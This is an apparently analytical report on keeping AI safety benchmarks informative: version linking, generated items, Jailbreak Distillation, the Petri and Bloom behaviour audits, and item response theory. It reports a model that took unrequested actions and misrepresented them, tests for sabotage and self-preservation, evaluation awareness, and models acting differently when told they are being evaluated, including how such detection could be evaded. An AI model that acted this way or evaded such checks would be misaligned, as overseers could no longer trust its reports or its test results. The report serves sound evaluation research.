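Subtracting the average change from every old score is a poor substitute. AIR-BENCH scores fell by 0.06 on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.03. The correction would lower Kimi K2's score from 0.81 to 0.75, still 0.13 above its actual score on the new prompts. Statistical methods can link versions more accurately if the versions share some items or models.

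Extending a test can also make its new scores incomparable with its old ones. On the new English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65, just ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 0.64. With the Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts included, it scored 0.53 while Llama stayed at 0.64. Both results may be correct, but they measure safety on different sets of prompts. If the headline score switched from the first set to the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash would appear less safe even if the model hadn't changed.

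A new judge causes the same problem but is easier to deal with. If the owner has kept the models' old responses, the new judge can rescore them without anyone needing access to the old models. This doesn't work for new items, because no old responses to them exist.

Clear version labels prevent the simplest mistakes by showing readers which scores they can compare. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that each release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so scores within a release can be compared fairly. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation software, lets users choose a release by date, according to its *LiveBench* documentation. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) keeps the old results of a programming benchmark under the version that produced them. However, these labels do not show how scores on one version relate to scores on the next.

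### Money, staff and abandoned leaderboards

Each update requires new items and new test runs. White and colleagues planned to test up to 50 models on 200 questions a month, or at most 10,000 answers, which they considered easily affordable. To stay within this limit, they keep only about two versions of each model family on the leaderboard. This saves money but removes older models that could help link new versions of the benchmark to old ones.

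Tests of agents cost much more. In the Android benchmark, one run of GPT-6 Astra through 30 programming tasks took 7.9 hours and cost about $376. Testing 50 models at that price would cost nearly $19,000 per update. The results would still be imprecise with only 30 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 28%, with a range of 13% to 42%. Gray Swan's prizes average more than $50,000 per competition, not counting staff and computing.

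Staff also have to fix mistakes in new items and scoring programs. In the month of its release, LiveBench (2024) removed a reasoning task because the scoring program had trouble reading answers, which made the results misleading. Updates also create work for other people. For example, Inspect Evals warns that a new type of LiveBench task might break its software.

Not every benchmark owner keeps up with the updates. Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards are not regularly updated and may lack recent models. If LiveBench's maintainers stopped updating it, all its questions would be public within a month, and people might still trust it as fresh even though it had become a fixed benchmark. Users therefore need to check the date of a benchmark's newest items, not just whether it is labelled "live".

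Automation makes an owner less likely to stop updating a benchmark, and *AIR-BENCH Live* has released its code so that others can run the updates. But a developer could also use the code to generate thousands of similar prompts and train a model to refuse them before the next version is written, which would raise the model's score on that version. The new version would then no longer be a fully independent test, even though its prompts contained no copied text. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep part of the process private or regularly change how it produces the prompts.

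## Generated test items

A living benchmark needs a steady supply of new items, but people write them slowly. A template, a program or a language model can produce thousands in a day, and *AIR-BENCH Live* uses a language model to do this. Each method changes only some parts of an item.

| Method | What is new in each item | What stays the same | How the item is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | names and numbers | the text and the steps of the solution | comparison with a calculated answer |
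| Program | the structure of the task and its values | the rules for building tasks | comparison with a calculated answer |
| Language model | wording, setting and course of the conversation | the author's description of what to test | usually a judge model |

### A million variants of one question

The template "[Name] buys [*a*] boxes of [*b*] pencils and gives away [*c*] pencils. How many are left?" yields a million questions, even with the same name, if *a* and *b* can be any number from 11 to 110 and *c* any number from 1 to 100. A few leaked questions would do little damage, because a new test can use different ones. But every question requires one multiplication and one subtraction, so a model that can do both will pass nearly all of them, and its score doesn't measure how well it handles fractions or longer problems.

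Extra variants also add little statistical information. Suppose a benchmark has *k* templates with *m* variants each, and a model's results on two variants of the same template have a correlation of ρ. As a measure of the wider skill, the benchmark is worth

effective number of items = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 100 templates, 50 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 questions give as much information as about 196 independent ones. Adding more variants can't raise that number above *k*/ρ, which is 200 here. At the same correlation, the million pencil questions would give only as much information as two independent ones, because they all come from one template.

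The same limit applies to refusal tests. A builder could put thousands of bank names into a request for a fraudulent email, but a model that has learned to decline the request will probably decline it for every bank. This may help explain why Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between templated benchmarks and others.

Programs can also change the steps of the solution. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites iGSM, whose program builds arithmetic problems from a graph of quantities that depend on one another. The program also produces the correct answer, so scoring needs no judge model. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes a simpler program that picks a template, fills in the names and numbers, and accepts only an exact match with the correct answer.

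This kind of scoring suits dangerous-capability tests. For example, a program could build practice networks with different layouts and check whether a model finds the hidden flag. It also works for some behaviour tests, since a program can check whether a model edited files it should have left alone. It doesn't work for most refusal tests, which have no answer key.

### Whether changed numbers lower scores

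GSM-Symbolic, from researchers at Apple and Washington State University, was an influential early test of templates. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They set conditions on the numbers, such as requiring whole-number answers, and reviewed ten variants of each template by hand. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

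They tested 25 models. The table gives some of the results, including those for a harder version with two extra conditions in each question.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% |
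| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |

Most models scored lower on the new variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesized that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

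The statistical evidence for a general drop is weak. With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a fall of 6 points could be due to chance. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalyzed the published scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better.

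Two of those four significant results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are doubtful because they depend on scores that may be copying errors. The published table gives the base and chat versions of Gemma-7b identical scores and standard deviations on the variants, although the two versions differ by 17 points on the original questions. The base and chat versions of Llama3-8b also have identical scores and standard deviations on the variants.

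The new questions were also harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. The reanalysis estimated that these larger numbers would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. If other templates had similar ranges, arithmetic errors could account for much of the model's 5.9-point drop.

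Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that statistical significance depends on the assumptions. In their own test, they treat the score on the original questions as exact and check whether the 50 new scores differ from it. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but think extensive statistical testing adds little to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, when about one would be expected by chance. The team confirmed that numbers in the variants tend to be larger, and after they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Only two models showed a change that they could not explain except by learned patterns.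 So changing the values probably exposed some memorization, but in far fewer models than the original paper implied.

Evidence on newer models is mixed but mostly points to smaller drops. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reported that all the recent models it tested still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that three models' scores fell by an average of only 1.4 points when they reasoned step by step, and 4.3 points when they had to answer immediately. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made graded changes to the same 100 problems and found that stronger models largely coped with changes in format and wording.

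If a model's score doesn't fall when the numbers in a problem change, that rules out one kind of memorization. Longer problems can also separate models that have all mastered the basic skill, which new numbers alone can't do. GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview scored 1 point apart on the ordinary variants and almost 22 points apart on variants with two extra conditions. Changing only the values in a template therefore usually won't delay saturation, but making its difficulty adjustable can.

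Generated changes can also damage a test item. Mirzadeh and colleagues added details that were meant to be irrelevant, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score dropped to 63.1%, partly because models subtracted the objects these details mentioned. But a reader might reasonably wonder why the question mentions the small kiwis at all. Once the ambiguous details are removed, the score of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, barely drops when the remaining ones are added. Template builders have to check that each change leaves the correct answer unchanged and clear.

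### Jailbreak Distillation

Language models can vary much more than names and numbers. Jailbreak Distillation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, uses them to renew the wording of a refusal test in four steps:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Use existing automated attack methods to turn each request into many candidate prompts, with the help of four small open models, called development models.
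3. Try the candidates on the development models and count how many of the four each prompt defeats.
4. Select 500 prompts for the benchmark.

The selection relies on the idea that a prompt that works against several models will probably work against others too. It also makes comparisons fairer than adaptive attacks do, because every model receives the same prompts.

Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by three criteria:

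- **Effectiveness** is the average attack success rate across the models under test.
- **Separation** is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.
- **Diversity** has two measures. Coverage is the share of the 200 requests that appear in the benchmark, and versatility is the share that produce at least one harmful response, averaged across models.

The criteria can conflict. The most effective set of prompts separated fewer pairs of models than HarmBench's fixed prompts and left out 45 of the 200 requests. Choosing prompts evenly across requests kept all 200 and raised versatility from 66.9% to 85.4%, but reduced effectiveness.

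The team then tested the most effective set of prompts on 13 models that it had not used to build the set, including larger, newer and specialized ones. They report success rates above 60% on all 13, and on ten the rate was higher than the average for the development models. However, a separate table in the paper lists a version of Llama 3 8B on which only 7% of the prompts succeeded.

A renewed benchmark should also rank models consistently. Zhang and colleagues built a second set of prompts and compared how the two sets ranked ten models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.822, which means 41 of the 45 pairs of models kept their order. This is good evidence that one regeneration preserves most of the ranking, and it is stronger than LiveBench's evidence because the two sets shared no prompts. It doesn't show what would happen after several years of new models and attacks.

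### Model-written behaviour tests

A behaviour test needs a situation as well as a prompt. Anthropic has released two tools that generate these situations, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025.

In Petri, a person writes a short "seed instruction" that describes what to investigate. An auditor model then develops the scenario, playing the user and inventing tool results, while the model under test responds. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, users of the current version can choose a different model for each role. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

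Petri explores a model's behavior broadly, whereas Bloom measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behavior, with any example transcripts, and works out what the test should measure.
2. **Ideation.** It writes scenarios that might bring out the behavior.
3. **Rollout.** It acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and the tools.
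4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears.

In only a few days, the team designed and generated tests of four behaviors, including sabotage and self-preservation. They ran the tests on 16 models. Their main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

#### Agreement with people and known differences

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the judge models they tried. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The correlation may also be slightly too high, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

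To test whether the scenarios bring out the right behavior, which agreement with people doesn't establish, the team instructed models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom separated the altered models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. These results are encouraging, but a model that follows an instruction to flatter people is much easier to detect than one that hides its behavior.

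#### Stability across generations

Bloom writes different scenarios on each run, even with the same settings. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 transcripts for each model and behavior, and the overall rates usually varied little between sets. When a single scenario was repeated, its scores were consistent if it almost always or almost never produced the behavior, but scores for scenarios in between could change. A rate from many scenarios is therefore more trustworthy than any one transcript.

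Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a test of whether models favor themselves when judging, the team measured agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Agreement was 0.66 across different numbers of examples, 0.63 across different conversation lengths, and only 0.38 across different amounts of reasoning by the evaluating model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased model in nearly every version, while the order of the other models changed. Gupta and colleagues recommend citing Bloom results with their settings, which work like the version number of a living benchmark.

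#### Petri's revisions in 2026

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. The new scenarios include collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every instruction, and three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. Each model under test therefore received 1,086 sets of scores.

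Anthropic warns that these scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Their absolute size depends on how many instructions could bring out a given behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. An average deception score from Petri doesn't estimate how often a model deceives people in real use.

Petri 3.0 followed later in 2026. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, it makes the auditor and the model under test separate components that users can customize, and it has an add-on called Dish that simulates the conditions in which people really use a model.

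### The author's idea of the danger

Generating new test items does not ensure that they stay relevant. Every Jailbreak Distillation prompt comes from one of 200 HarmBench requests, so every new version will omit any danger missing from that list. Bloom has the same limit because it starts with a person's description of a behavior.

A model that writes test items adds its own assumptions to them. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A thousand questions from one model may therefore cover a narrower range than a hundred from several.

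Giving the model examples can further narrow the range of scenarios it generates. When Gupta and colleagues gave Opus 4.1 no examples for the self-favoring test, it designed a different but equally valid kind of scenario. A single example made the tests better at bringing out the behavior, and more examples of the same kind added little. Test builders may have to give up some variety to get a stronger test.

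Exploratory tools partly answer this objection, because a broad audit can reveal patterns that nobody specified. In Petri's transcripts, Anthropic noticed that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. But people still had to write the situations that led to this behavior, and they have to add seeds for new dangers. Anthropic recommends drawing ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues.

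### Artificial scenarios

A model that invents a company, its staff and its computer system may leave signs that the setting is fake, which can trigger evaluation awareness. The realism filter in Petri 2.0 is a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the older seed instructions, for example by adding specific names and places so that the auditor had less to invent.

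| Change | Median fall in how often Claude models mentioned a test |
|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | 21.7% |
| Classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unspoken recognition too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. The greater realism also unintentionally led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, apparently because the opportunities now appeared later and among ordinary material, where the models missed or ignored them. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the models had become more restrained.

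Giving the auditor model real materials improves realism more than only getting it to invent better ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri's auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. For audits of cheating on programming tasks, the "realism win rate", which measures how hard the transcripts are to tell from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had apparently produced about the right rate in this case.

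Models can also learn to recognize generated scenarios. Gupta and colleagues found that newer Claude models often showed evaluation awareness, and they warn that this could get worse if later models train on Bloom's output. New scenarios from the same tool may share a recognizable style even if no text repeats.

### Bias towards related models

Models related to those used to build a jailbreak benchmark could look less safe on it, the same bias as in Dynabench. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues removed the Llama or Gemma models from development and rebuilt the benchmark. Attack success on four related models fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and only one of them changed rank.

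All four changes were in the direction that bias would produce, but they were too small to matter. The check was not very sensitive, though. Three of the four models had success rates of at least 90% and the other had 7%, so the prompts succeeded or failed almost regardless of who had helped write them. A model with a success rate near 50% would have been a better test.

In behaviour tests, the choice of generator can change the result substantially. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same scenarios. With most of the four, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points out of 10 on the trait of growing enthusiasm, but with GPT-5 they differed by only 1 point. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

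Petri 2.0 uses auditors from two companies and judges from three to reduce its dependence on any one model. But the two models with the best overall results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came from the companies that supplied the auditors. These two models may be safer than the others, or having the same developer as an auditor may have affected their scores. Repeating the audit with an auditor from a third company would help show whether it did.

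### Judges that fall behind

A judge that works well today may fail on the next generation of models. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where the judge would have to check whether a difficult proof is correct or whether code works, because the judge may not be capable enough. The same problem could affect a test of sabotage. If a stronger model got better at hiding damage in code that the judge couldn't follow, its score would look safer.

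Newer judges are not necessarily better. When the team had each judge score the same transcript five times, Claude models almost always repeated their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably on some tests. A builder who replaces a judge has to compare the new one's scores with human ratings again, using transcripts from current models.

Scoring with a program avoids this problem when the result is a fact the program can check, such as a number or a changed file. For other behavior, rescoring old transcripts with a stronger judge can correct the scores, but not a release decision that a company has already made.

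Nobody has yet followed a generated safety benchmark for long enough to learn when it stops being informative. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation in fully synthetic benchmarks, but those benchmarks were recent, so their age could explain the result.

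## Choosing informative items and linking versions

A generator can supply thousands of items, but many of them will reveal almost nothing about a particular model. School and professional examiners work out how much each question contributes with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a test-taker passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*)))

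Here *t* is the test-taker's level, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its sharpness, or how abruptly the chance of passing rises around that difficulty. An AI model whose level equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. On a refusal test, a high level means a strong tendency to refuse, and a difficult item is a harmful request that many models answer.

Statisticians estimate these numbers from a table with one row per model and one column per item. The result on one item then provides this much information about the model's level:

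information = *a*²P(1 − P)

For an item with *a* = 2, the values are:

| Model's level | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| equal to the item's difficulty | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 unit above | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 units above | 98% | 0.07 |
| 3 units above | 99.8% | 0.01 |

A single item is saturated when a model's level is so far above the item's difficulty that the item provides little information about that level. Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated level is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. About 14 items with difficulty two units below the model's level provide as much information as one well-matched item.

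### Shorter tests

An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of a model's level, gives the model the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies this method to language models. It uses the simpler Rasch model, which assumes that all items distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker models.

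In a study published in June 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues used the two-parameter version for adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks. They set aside ten models at a time and estimated the item parameters from the rest. They counted how many items the adaptive test needed for its ranking of those ten models to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | All items | Items needed | Saving | Correlation with equally many random items |
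|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-BENCH 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.74 |
| Anthropic's red-team set | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.79 |
| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | – | 0.97 |

Wherever the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items. But on HarmBench, 17 random items did just as well, so the reduction there came from redundancy in the benchmark. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection needed only about 556 items and beat the adaptive method. Some models can also swap ranks at a correlation of 0.90. Six items can be enough to sort a varied group of models, but not to tell which of two similar models is safer.

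*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on August 5, 2026, covers 192 models and eight benchmarks. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the hard part of OR-Bench, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful when each response is expensive, or when a developer wants to check a model many times during training.

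Very short tests are more vulnerable to contamination. One leaked item is 10% of a ten-item test but only 0.25% of HarmBench. Adaptive tests also repeatedly select the most discriminating items, and anyone who has the item parameters can predict which ones those are.

### Differences near the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can separate models whose scores have saturated. On Anthropic's red-team set, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They note that models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% look similarly safe but can differ by nearly five units. On HarmBench, 19 models scored between 95% and 100%, and none scored above 95% on AIR-BENCH 2024.

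The raw scores already separate those two models. On 1,000 items, they correspond to 43 failures and one failure, a gap of more than six standard errors. IRT stretches the top of the scale, but its estimates there still depend on the same few failures. Suppose all 1,000 items were identical, with *a* = 1. A model with one failure would be placed 6.9 units above the items' difficulty, and a second failure would lower that to 6.2. Near the middle of the scale, one more failure would lower the estimate by only 0.004. The actual method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which reduces these jumps but adds no evidence.

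Near the ceiling, a single verdict can therefore noticeably change a model's estimated level, and the judge may have got it wrong. For both benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues used HELM Safety results and counted a response as safe only if it received the top rating, so a cautious answer with one doubtful sentence could count as a failure.

A model's estimated level also depends on which items it fails. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different levels, because sharper items, which separate stronger models from weaker ones more clearly, count for more. When scores are near the ceiling, the sharpness of many items is uncertain because few models have failed them.

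A better check is to add harder items and see whether the estimate holds. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, did this for refusals of harmful requests. They used nine open reference models to set the difficulty of 293 items, then tested models that turned out to be stricter than all nine. A short adaptive test estimated one of them, Falcon-H1R-7B, at 4.91. After the team added 47 items close to the model's own level, the estimate fell to 3.12. For two other models above the reference range, adding items in the same way changed the estimate by at most 0.1. An estimate beyond the range of the reference models can therefore be about right or badly wrong, and testers can't tell which from the original items.

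### Two or three traits behind eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also examines whether different safety benchmarks measure the same thing. It estimates a separate level for each model on each benchmark, then looks for a few underlying factors that explain how the levels vary together. Three factors explain 77% of the variance among 134 models, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one. According to the study, at least two factors are well established and the third is a modest addition.

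| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark; OR-Bench in the opposite direction | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a similarity score; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | search for set phrases |

The benchmarks group by type of judge as well as by subject. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, for instance, may be grouped together partly because both count particular phrases as refusals. Rescoring all the responses with a single judge would help separate the effect of the judge from that of the subject.

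In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found mainly one factor in 61 configurations of 16 models. They used a single judge and only jailbreak prompts, in ten languages, so a broader collection could still reveal more factors.

The first factor shows why averaging safety benchmarks can mislead. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench, so their scores on the first two were negatively correlated with their OR-Bench scores (between −0.67 and −0.77). These opposing scores partly cancel in a plain average of the three. Reversing the OR-Bench score prevents this, and 25 items then reproduce the average's ranking of models much better (a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79). But the new average measures how much a model refuses, so a model that refused everything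 would rank first.

### Detecting unusual patterns of responses

IRT also predicts which items a model at a given level should pass. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Examiners use such patterns to look for cheating or careless answers.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests whether the same check can detect a model that changes its behavior during an evaluation. The researchers gave models a system prompt saying they were being evaluated and telling them to act with maximum caution. They call this "sandbagging", which usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the models refused more and so looked safer. In the selective versions, a model became more cautious only in its weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The check flagged a run if its pattern was at least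 as unusual as those of the most unusual 10% of ordinary models, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| When the model was extra cautious | Share of runs flagged, by type of prompt |
|---|---|
| only in its weakest category | 80–100% |
| only after a trigger phrase | 90–100% |
| on every item | 18–70% |

Each percentage comes from 10 or 11 runs. The lowest selective result, eight detections in ten runs, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The check often missed models that were cautious on every item, because they resembled ordinary strict models. Comparing a model's level with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. The comparison works only if the model behaved normally when the evaluator made the earlier estimate.

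A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high if the behavior is rare. If one model in 20 were selectively cautious and the check caught 90% of such models, only about a third of the flagged models would be selectively cautious, so a flag is a reason to investigate further.

The experiment did not test the hardest cases. Its models followed a simple instruction, whereas a model that had learned to evade detection could choose its responses to match those of an ordinary strict model. The methods might not catch such a model, a limitation acknowledged in the study. The experiment also didn't test deliberate failure on dangerous-capability tests, where underperformance would hide a danger. And if some of the ordinary models already become more cautious when they recognize a test, the check treats that behavior as normal.

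Response patterns can also show that a provider has changed a model without announcing it. When the researchers retested one online service after two months, its results differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. Ordinary variation was expected to account for about 2%, so scores from before the change no longer described the service.

### Placing two versions on one scale

IRT can help with the main drawback of living benchmarks, which is that scores from different versions are not comparable. The formula depends only on the difference between *t* and *b*, so adding the same number to every level and every difficulty does not change its result. Two versions that statisticians analyze separately therefore have different zero points. If some items appear in both versions, statisticians can compare each item's two difficulty estimates to find how far apart the zero points are.

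In the following invented example, all items are equally sharp, and three of them appear in both versions:

| Shared item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Adding 0.8 to a level on the new scale converts it to the old scale. A new model at 0.5 on the new scale is at 1.3 on the old scale. If its predecessor was at 1.0 on the old scale, the new model has improved by 0.3.

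Now suppose that item C leaked and the newer models trained on it. They pass it more often, so its difficulty on the new scale appears to be −1.4 instead of 0.1. The difference for item C becomes 2.3, which raises the average difference from 0.8 to 1.3. The new model now seems to be at 1.8 on the old scale, so its improvement appears to be 0.8 instead of 0.3.

A careful analyst would notice that item C disagrees with A and B and drop it. If all three had leaked to the same extent, they would still agree, and the analyst would miss the error. Shared items are especially likely to leak because they stay in use longest, so a benchmark's owner has good reason to keep them private.

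Zhang, Patel and colleagues faced a similar problem in comparing languages. They set aside prompts that nearly all or almost none of the models handled safely, then chose the 40 remaining prompts whose behavior differed least between English and the other languages. A benchmark owner could select shared items for a new version in the same way.

A benchmark owner who still has access to enough old models can also link two versions without shared items, by running those models on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that a language model can take every part of an examination, which people can rarely do. Linking through either shared items or shared models requires each model's result on each item, which many benchmark owners don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should, partly because such data can reveal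 contamination and faulty items.

### Linked scales in practice

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) adds new general capability benchmarks to an existing scale one at a time while keeping the parameters of earlier items fixed. Wang, Yu and Zhang's study applies the same idea to safety, with separate scales for refusals of harmful requests and for over-refusal. When a model is outside the range of the nine reference models, a program searches for new items that the model passes about half the time. The reference models then answer those items, which places the items on the original scale.

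When Wang and colleagues removed any one reference model, the order of item difficulties on the harmful-requests scale hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.992). Extending the scale to much more difficult items is harder. Under their statistical model, even the strictest reference model would pass an item at 3.2 only about 10% of the time, so the reference models provide little information about how difficult such an item is. Repeating each item 40 times reduces random error, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove a judge's consistent biases.

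The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, already combines results from older benchmarks, such as Cybench, and newer ones, such as ExploitBench, into a single scale of hacking skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model released in June, was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The linked scale makes such comparisons possible even though Cybench can no longer separate the leading models.

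One number per model can also hide differences between skills. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, but on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, at 70.5% to 65.6%.

METR's time horizons show how uncertain a link can be when few models connect two versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so adding a constant, as in the invented example, would be wrong here. A trend that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one, even though the models had not changed.

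Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would take about 31 shared models. Twelve models gave their own answers to both the 2024 and 2026 AIR-BENCH prompts, which could support only a rough link between the two versions. Examples of routine linking between versions of refusal benchmarks are still hard to find.

### When the items lack information

IRT needs results from many models. Exams, by comparison, usually have thousands of test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there are few models or their abilities cluster.

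The UK study found the same problem in real data. Its researchers split the models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 sharpest HarmBench items. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated sharpness. A correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. Without such a correction, a short test may consist largely of items that looked sharp by chance.

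An easy benchmark is uninformative even when its item parameters are estimated perfectly. Suppose a model is three units above the difficulty of all 400 items in a test, each with *a* = 2. It would fail about one of them. The 400 items provide slightly less information than four items matched to the model's level, and the standard error of the estimated level is about 0.5. Whichever ten items an adaptive test chose, the standard error would rise to about 3.2.

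Item parameters also reflect how a particular group of models responded, so Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as permanent properties of the items. A short test that suits the models of 2026 may be too easy for their successors. If so, the benchmark's owner has to write and calibrate harder items, and if the danger now comes from tool use rather than chat, the new items have to involve tools.
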